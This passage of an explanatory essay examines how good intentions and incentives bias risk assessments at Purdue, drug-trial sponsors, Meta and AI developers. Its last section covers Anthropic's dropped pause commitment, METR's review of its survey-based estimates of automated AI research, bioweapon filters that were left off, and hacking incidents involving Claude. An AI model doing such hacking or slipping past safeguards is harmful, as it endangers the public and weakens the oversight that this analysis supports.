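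Prosecutors did not charge any of the Sacklers in either case. Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, wrote in 2001 that people who abused the drug were "the culprits and the problem". Bandura calls this attribution of blame. Blaming abusers also meant the company didn't have to ask whether its own patients were becoming addicted.

Kathe Sackler, a former vice president and board member, testified to a committee of the House of Representatives on 17 December 2020. She said she had asked herself whether she could have acted differently, given what she knew and believed at the time, and had found nothing. She was pleading ignorance as well as good intentions, and in Cushman's experiments people's beliefs affected how harshly others judged them much more than their desires did. She also said she had relied on what managers told the board. Because of structural secrecy, that could have been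 true of a director in 1998. After the 2007 plea, though, the board knew that employees had misled doctors about addiction, and a director who kept trusting reassuring reports from the same company was at best negligent.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who hadn't agreed to it. A new settlement is worth $7.4 billion, most of it from the family. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which will help pay for the settlement.

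### How a trial can favour its sponsor without false data

Vioxx and OxyContin are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how common such bias is. Comparing many studies gives a better idea. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the product worked (a risk ratio of 1.27) and to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34). If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

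The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Only four papers compared results about harms. The risk ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsors' studies make products look safer.

The sponsored studies were not sloppier. They did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which drug. A sponsor can get a favourable result in other ways:

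- It can ask an easy question. A "non-inferiority" trial asks only whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, 55 of 57 industry-funded trials that asked this or a similar question gave the sponsor the answer it wanted.
- It can choose a weak rival, or give a strong one at too low a dose.
- It can leave out the patients most likely to be harmed. VIGOR excluded people with serious heart disease. A Merck scientist had suggested in 1997 that doing so might keep a difference in heart problems from being "evident".
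- It can stop counting harms before it stops counting benefits.
- It can publish the trials it likes and leave the others in a drawer.
- It can write a conclusion that is rosier than the results. The Cochrane reviewers found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies.

People can do most of these things in good faith. There are ethical reasons for keeping heart patients out of a trial, and a scientist who believes in a drug may think a disappointing trial had too many flaws to be worth publishing. If she doesn't look as hard for flaws in the successful trials, the published record will mislead readers even though every number in it is correct. Suppose twenty trials compare two equally good drugs, and ten favour each. If the maker of one drug publishes all ten of its successes and only four of its failures, readers will see it win 10 trials out of 14.

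Sponsored drugs might also do better because companies choose to test their best ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

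Unpublished trials explained most of this difference. It was smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes failures harder to hide. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses or patients to favour their own drugs, though she could check only features the trials reported.

A later review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), pooled research covering 2,725 trials and found no reliable link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But trials in which the funder was likely to have influenced the work exaggerated the benefits by 12 per cent on average (interval 3 to 21 per cent). Nejstgaard and colleagues want others to confirm this result. If it is confirmed, bias depends on how much control a company has over a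 trial, and a company could fund research without biasing it by giving up that control.

Selective publication misleads outsiders more than the company's own scientists, who have seen the failed trials. But people who join the company later learn about the drug partly from the same journals as everyone else, and they may sincerely trust a record that their predecessors selected.

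## How did social media companies use their mission to explain harm?

Facebook's leaders long described its purpose as connecting people, and in 2016 one of them argued that this purpose justified growth even if some users died. Since then the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has mostly disputed that its products cause harm instead of arguing that the harm is justified. Juries in two states found against Meta in 2026 over harm to young users. Scientists still disagree about how much its products hurt the average teenager, so a low estimate of the danger doesn't by itself prove that Meta's judgement was biased.

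### "We connect people"

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, sent colleagues a memo titled "The Ugly". The day before, a gunman in Chicago had killed a man who was broadcasting live on Facebook. BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, and the full text is in The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018). Bosworth argued as follows:

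1. Facebook connects people.
2. Some of them will use the connection well. Someone may find love, or decide against suicide.
3. Others will use it badly. Bullies may drive someone to their death, or terrorists may plan an attack with Facebook's tools.
4. Facebook's staff believe in connecting people so deeply that whatever helps them "connect more people more often is *de facto* good".
5. So all the company's work on growth is justified, including its "questionable contact importing practices" and whatever it may one day have to do in China.

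Bosworth's argument best fits Bandura's concept of moral justification. It is also a justification rather than an excuse in Austin's sense, because Bosworth accepted that Facebook might contribute to deaths but denied that this made its growth tactics wrong. It isn't moral licensing, because he appealed to the company's purpose and not to good deeds it had already done.

An inquiry can check Joan's figures when she says that a six-week delay would kill more people than needless shocks would, but Bosworth made no comparison that could be checked. He wrote that Facebook might save some lives and lead to other deaths, but didn't ask which number was larger, and his fourth step makes the answer irrelevant. By his reasoning, the growth tactics would still be good if bullying on Facebook killed ten people for every one the site saved. He also wrote that connecting people was perhaps the only area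 where the company's metrics "do tell the true story", but a count of new users doesn't include deaths.

Bosworth acknowledged how serious the danger was, at least in writing, but then gave his colleagues a reason not to measure it. A company that followed his argument could take weak precautions even if nobody there thought the risk was low.

After the leak, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with the memo "even when I wrote it". According to VentureBeat (2018), he said he had meant to provoke a debate, and that the debate had improved the company's tools. He was using good intentions to defend the memo itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most of the staff had strongly disagreed with it. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he said, adding that connecting people wasn't enough by itself and that the company had since changed its mission.

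Both men had an obvious reason to disown the memo by then. But a former employee told BuzzFeed that it was among Bosworth's least popular posts, so the memo is poor evidence of what the staff as a whole believed. The company's response to warnings is better evidence.

### Warnings from Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in 2018 that David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, had warned staff at Facebook's headquarters about this in 2015. Early that year, the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, though Myanmar had millions of users.

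Someone who thought connecting people was good in itself might have seen Facebook's rapid growth in Myanmar as a success and discounted Madden's warning. But a company with no mission might also have been slow to hire reviewers for a poor country that brought in little advertising. Madden's account doesn't show how the people who heard him weighed the danger.

Facebook later commissioned and paid for a review by BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses on social responsibility, but BSR kept control of the text. BSR carried out the work for the review, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), between May and September 2018. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. He added that the company had since invested heavily in solving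 the problem, and that BSR had recognised this.

Warofka described the harm as other people's misuse of the platform, but he didn't cite the company's mission as an excuse. His description is fair but incomplete. Facebook's staff didn't burn the villages themselves, but he didn't address how much Facebook's own system for ranking posts helped the hatred spread.

Facebook (2018) called the assessment independent. BSR's editorial control was a real safeguard, but Facebook paid for the review, so it wasn't strictly independent. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and argued that journalists had taken it for more of a confession than it was. That summer, United Nations investigators had called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective".

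### What Instagram's research on teenagers found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the *Wall Street Journal* the company's internal research on Instagram, which it owned. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, replied that the figure covered only girls who had already said they had body image problems, and that some of the research relied on just 40 teenagers. She also said that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse.

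Her first point makes a large difference. If 300 of every 1,000 girls had such problems (an invented figure), one in three of them would be 100 girls, or a tenth of all the girls. The finding also relied on the answers of only about 150 teenagers, out of a few thousand users surveyed, according to NPR. With a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two-fifths.

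The slides also could not show how Instagram had affected anyone, because the researchers had asked girls what they thought was affecting them and had not compared these girls with similar ones who didn't use Instagram. A girl may blame the app for a worry she would have had anyway, or fail to notice a harm it does cause.

However, the same weakness undermines Raychoudhury's third point. Girls who said Instagram eased their loneliness may have been just as mistaken as girls who blamed it for how they felt about their bodies. She discounted the unwelcome answers but accepted the welcome ones. People do this when they ask whether they *must* believe unwelcome evidence but only whether they *can* believe welcome evidence. But any spokesperson answering a hostile newspaper story would do the same, whatever she believed in private.

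Lawsuits later made more of the research public, and in June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted some of it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being described addiction as common on Instagram. One employee called Instagram "a drug" and complained that Adam Mosseri, who runs it, "doesn't want to hear it". In a 2023 presentation, researchers reported that 56 per cent of the teenagers they surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, so the company had a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use as well as one to encourage it.

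Executives were more reassuring in public. Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he didn't believe the research suggested the products were addictive. Zuckerberg said the same year that using social apps to connect with people could be good for mental health, and that Meta's platforms helped people stay close to those they cared about.

Bosworth had argued that the mission of connecting people was worth some harm, while Zuckerberg offered connection as a reason to think that the products did people good. Zuckerberg's argument is more likely to distort a risk assessment, because it encourages people to infer a low risk from a large benefit, as participants in Finucane and colleagues' study did with nuclear power. The inference has some basis, since lonely teenagers may well gain from talking to friends, but a feature that helps them keep in touch may also keep other teenagers awake until four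 in the morning.

### The study that Meta stopped

Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, an internal study in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the result. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta wrote that it had "lied to Congress about what it knew".

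LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) gives Meta's fullest answer. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it, and that this showed nothing about Facebook's real effect. He said the researchers had planned to overcome such expectations, but stopped the research when a pilot showed that their method didn't work.

This is a reasonable scientific objection. In a drug trial, researchers can give half the patients a placebo, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Meta could also have trusted the opposite result more without being biased, because if people who expected to feel better had felt worse, their expectations couldn't have explained it.

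Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) quotes staff who thought the study did show a causal effect. Another employee asked whether keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad" and hiding it. Stone's objection explains why Meta might have abandoned the method, but not why it withheld the result, since it could have published the pilot with a warning about expectations. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* reports that Meta asked the court to strike the documents behind the allegations.

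Stone was right that public studies had found much the same thing. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott later led a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Meta buried one small study but helped outside academics with this larger one, which pointed the same way. Both published experiments tested adults, and participants' expectations could also have affected their results.

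Two former Meta researchers have described something closer to wilful ignorance. Savage (2025) told the Senate in written answers that the company's legal team had stopped her from doing original research on harm to children in virtual reality. She used public app reviews instead. Sattizahn (2025) answered questions about similar claims. Meta disputes these claims, saying that its lawyers don't approve or reject research projects and never edit results. If Savage is right, Meta's estimate of the danger to those children was low partly because the company had stopped her from studying it directly.

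### What juries and judges decided in 2026

| Case | Position at the end of October 2026 | Decision about Meta's knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | $6 million against Meta and YouTube; Meta has appealed | Knew or should have known of the danger; acted with malice, oppression or fraud |
| New Mexico, child safety | $375 million from the jury, $567 million more from a judge | Knowingly harmed children's mental health; hid what it knew about sexual exploitation |
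| State attorneys general, federal court | Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion | None |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled; trial due to continue against Snap | None |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion; Meta says it will appeal | Deceived users intentionally |

K.G.M., a young woman, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. In March 2026 a jury found the companies that run both platforms negligent after more than 40 hours of deliberation (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The Daily Journal reports the jurors split ten to two.

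Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the jury concluded executives knew their products were addictive. But under the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors only had to decide whether Meta knew, *or should reasonably have known*, that Instagram's design was likely to be dangerous to minors. They could have answered yes even if Meta had sincerely but carelessly concluded that Instagram was safe.

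On punitive damages, jurors went further and found clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages. Nine of the twelve agreed, the California Globe reported. Under Californian law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jurors could have reached this finding without believing that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children. Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, and people can be reckless even when they mean well.

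In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial in the youth social media addiction case (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta has appealed, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

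The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury in a child safety case decided Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. According to PBS, Meta argued in its defence that it discloses the risks and tries to remove harmful content.

The clearest finding about intent concerns privacy, not teenagers' health. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew identified 26 deceptive statements by Meta over more than 11 years. Meta continued to make its promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) adds that the judge called the deception intentional, and that Meta is confident of winning its appeal. Even if the ruling stands, intentional deception about privacy wouldn't prove that Meta was insincere about teenagers' health.

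The federal case might have established more about what Meta's leaders believed, but the company settled in August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta had argued that nobody could knowingly lie about addiction while the science was unsettled, and that the beliefs of some employees didn't show what Zuckerberg or Mosseri believed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled only that the case could go to trial, because she thought there was enough evidence for a jury to decide otherwise. Staff had emailed Zuckerberg research on problematic use in 2019, and he agreed under oath that Meta knew it was a real issue for "a meaningful portion" of users.

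The public has learned even less from other cases. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida teenager who withdrew days before his trial in July. Meta settled with two more teenagers in late October, when thousands of lawsuits were still pending, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026). A settlement may reflect a company's guilt or its fear of what a jury would do.

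The verdicts are also limited evidence about psychology. Jurors knew that K.G.M. had come to harm, so they may have reasoned backwards from that harm to what Meta had known. They also saw messages that her lawyers had selected. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, some will hold almost any opinion, which is why Meta complains of "cherry-picked quotes", though that complaint is weaker when the message went to Zuckerberg.

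### Do these products harm teenagers?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Other researchers think the evidence is much weaker. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even that may overstate the effect, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

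In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes teenagers' health across the whole population. The US Surgeon General warned the same year that nobody could yet say it was sufficiently safe for them. Both can be right, because weak evidence of harm doesn't show that social media is safe.

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an app lowers the well-being of 2 teenagers in 100 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. Average well-being falls by 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 78,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. Among 10 million teenage users, though, 200,000 would be much worse off. A jury can therefore reasonably decide that Instagram harmed K.G.M. even if a scientist reasonably doubts that it harms most of her classmates.

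So an honest person at Meta could have concluded that Instagram does little harm to the average teenager. The case for bias has to rest on how the company handled evidence, for instance whether it would have discounted a favourable survey result as readily as an unfavourable one. Unsettled science is also a weaker defence for Meta, because the company could run larger experiments on its own products than anyone else and so was best placed to help settle the question.

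Outside scientists depend on the companies for much of their data and some of their money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses how companies can use this position to shape what people know about their products. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues measured these ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for them, or published with their staff.

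Researchers found industry ties for 49 per cent of the social media papers they examined, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself for only 20 per cent of them. The difference is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules covered. About a third of the academic editors also had industry ties.

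These figures may overstate the problem. A paper counted if even one author had a tie, and only 21 per cent of individual authors had one. A grant from Microsoft counted even if the paper was about Twitter. But the search missed most of the funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the true figures could be higher.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with ties to social media companies were more common in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work. That would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but the companies may simply have had more data to offer on sharing. Papers on mental health were about as likely to have ties as other papers. Nobody has yet compared the conclusions of mental health papers with and without ties, as Barnes and Bero did for reviews of passive smoking.

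## Do AI developers' good intentions weaken their risk assessments?

In the few cases that outsiders can check, AI companies have understated dangers more often than they have overstated them. But most of the errors were small, and on the best-documented question an independent expert made a larger error than the company. Good intentions may have contributed, but so may financial incentives, haste and simple mistakes, and nobody has separated their effects.

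### The argument for building it anyway

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, signed a one-sentence statement that treated AI as an extinction risk. All three companies went on building it. Their usual defence goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
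3. We are careful, and we will stay careful.
4. So we should build it.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument to Elon Musk in a 2015 e-mail, before they and others founded OpenAI. He thought that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI was meant to be a careful developer, but in 2021 a group of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to give safety more weight.

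In Austin's terms this is a justification. Developers who use it accept that the technology is dangerous and claim that it would be more dangerous without their involvement. Whether they are right depends on the facts, as with Joan's claim about the harm of delay.

The first premise is plausible as a claim that powerful AI will arrive, but weaker as a claim about when. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow AI development without regulators' help. But suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. While none has stopped, each can truthfully say that AI is coming anyway, and all three carry on.

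There is some evidence for the second premise. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Such policies later helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful newcomer cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points through better safeguards but adds 6 points by speeding up the race. It should stay out, because it would raise the risk by 1 point overall. If its founders overrate the benefit by a fifth and underrate the harm by a fifth, they will estimate a benefit of 6 points and a harm of 4.8, and start the company. Nobody can measure either effect, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

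To assess the third premise, developers have to predict their own future conduct, which people tend to do badly. This premise also matters most, because a developer who stops being careful is just one more competitor.

Salaries, shares, interesting work and the hope of being the person who makes AI go well all give developers a motive to conclude that they should build it. The developers may still be right, but their motives are a good reason to seek an independent opinion, just as a patient has good reason to ask another doctor when the surgeon recommending an operation earns money by performing it.

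### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's safety policy tested the third premise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety, and that one company might be unable to put some of the stricter safeguards in place alone. An executive told *Time*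 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets nonbinding public goals, grades itself on them, and publishes a risk report every three to six months.

All of these reasons could be sound. Anthropic could also have kept its promise on paper by defining the stricter safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and a company that only wanted to look good might have preferred the loose definitions. But every reason favoured carrying on, and uncertainty about thresholds is a strange reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic said that it is harder to persuade other companies to stop when tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, but that uncertainty doesn't make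 it safer to continue.

The promise had also been easy to make in 2023, when no model was near the levels at which it might have required the company to stop. The founders may have sincerely meant it and later found it too hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

The episode only partly fits the suspicion about well-meaning builders, because the company said it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low" for biological weapons while it loosened a precaution. Competition explains the loosening at least as well as bias does.

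### Critics and defenders

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a post about the move, he put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for preventing that, but he thought he could do some good at Anthropic.

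Carlsmith plainly didn't think AI was safe, so if his good intentions biased him, they probably biased his estimate of how much he and his employer would help. That estimate is partly a judgement of his own performance, and Thaler did find motivated reasoning in judgements of that kind. It may be years before anyone can tell whether Carlsmith was right.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the second premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everybody. On this view, a careful developer only helps bring that about sooner. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its argument relies on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. If the abilities arrive gradually, developers can learn from weaker systems before they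 build the dangerous ones, so care does help. The dispute is about how AI works, so evidence about developers' motives can't settle it.

Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, said the signatories all saw a threat in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

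Hendrycks is describing self-deception, which is harder to show than the conduct his organisation complained about. The organisation said Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. A company might have done all of this out of cynicism or out of a sincere belief that it had to stay ahead. The signatories include safety researchers, philosophers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and founders of other AI companies. Their agreement is striking, but they can't all have the same reason for it, and some would gain if customers trusted Anthropic less.

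Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar complaints a month earlier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose nine concerns included $500 billion in computing deals, the February policy change, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company raises everyone's standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thought this worked much better if the company was at the frontier. He conceded that some of the nine were mistakes, and listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting a California AI law, blocking biological questions aggressively and delaying its Mythos model.

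Acts that cost a company money are better evidence of good intentions than any mission statement, but they show only that the company sometimes puts safety before money. A reader who concludes from them that the computing deals must be acceptable is treating the company's record as a moral credential.

### Checking the estimates

A developer with a biased risk estimate can sound exactly like one with a good estimate. Telling them apart requires comparing the estimate with what happened or with an independent estimate. Nobody can compare forecasts of an AI catastrophe, the most disputed danger, with what happened, because there hasn't been one. But companies also estimate smaller things, and outsiders have checked a few of those estimates.

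The most thorough checks concern the danger that AI will take over AI research and improve models faster than people can make them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from this to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey favoured reassuring answers.

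- Staff said how likely it was that, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer on offer covered everything below 50 per cent, so a person who thought 40 per cent and a person who thought 0.1 per cent had to tick the same box.
- The crucial table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people gave a different answer from the lowest one. Anthropic contacted these people to clarify what they meant, but not the others. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.
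- One of the five had never directly said so. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Following up only the alarming answers, like repeating a medical test only when the result is bad, corrects errors in only one direction. Suppose that 8 of the 16 staff think the threshold is near, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. Six worried people and two unworried ones will then give alarming answers, so the total of 8 will be right by luck. If the company checks only those 8 answers, the two unworried people will withdraw theirs, but the two worried people who ticked the wrong box won't be asked, and the total will fall to 6.

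METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. So Anthropic's estimate was probably right, though its argument was poor. The survey could also have erred in the other direction. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had in fact made them 19 per cent slower.

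By August, Anthropic was saying publicly, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

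The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy had a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. With an estimate of 1.97 and wide uncertainty, the true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

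If Anthropic's researchers had deceived themselves, the private report would presumably have been as confident as the public one. Instead, they seem to have known how close they were, but the public report did not include their doubt. That looks more like a fault in reporting than in judgement. The caveat may have been lost only because summaries always lose caveats, but it was the one that mattered for the threshold.

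METR then made its own estimate, using internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, and a figure from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The figures don't all measure quite the same thing.

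| Source | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, August, public version | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, August, private version | Just below 2, plausibly more |
| Anthropic, early autumn, on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| METR, for October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

Greenblatt had no stake in Anthropic's reputation, and his estimate was further from METR's figure than the company's was. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. So people can underrate this danger without wanting Anthropic to succeed. The comparison makes the company look better than it should, though, because its researchers could see unreleased models that outsiders couldn't.

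It is also unclear which answer would have served Anthropic's interests. A risk report treats fast progress as a danger, but the company was preparing a share offering, where fast progress is a selling point. If Anthropic had cared only about money, it might have rounded 1.97 up.

Anthropic didn't dispute METR's findings. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought it already had. Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected of future models. In December, White wrote to a British parliamentary committee on Anthropic's behalf that the company broadly agreed with METR (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). She defended redacting evidence that could help rivals, but accepted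 that this made METR's work hard to verify. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Two of Anthropic's other errors also made its models look safer than they were. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it also revised its earlier rating of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is poor evidence of motivated reasoning because nobody seems to have avoided looking, although people who trust a safeguard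 have little reason to check that it is on.

The other error resembles Joan's loose cable. Calvin's list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that some incidents of hacking by Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the system, a claim it later backed away from. The system may well have been misconfigured, just as the cable on the test bench was loose, but that doesn't prove the product had no fault of its own.

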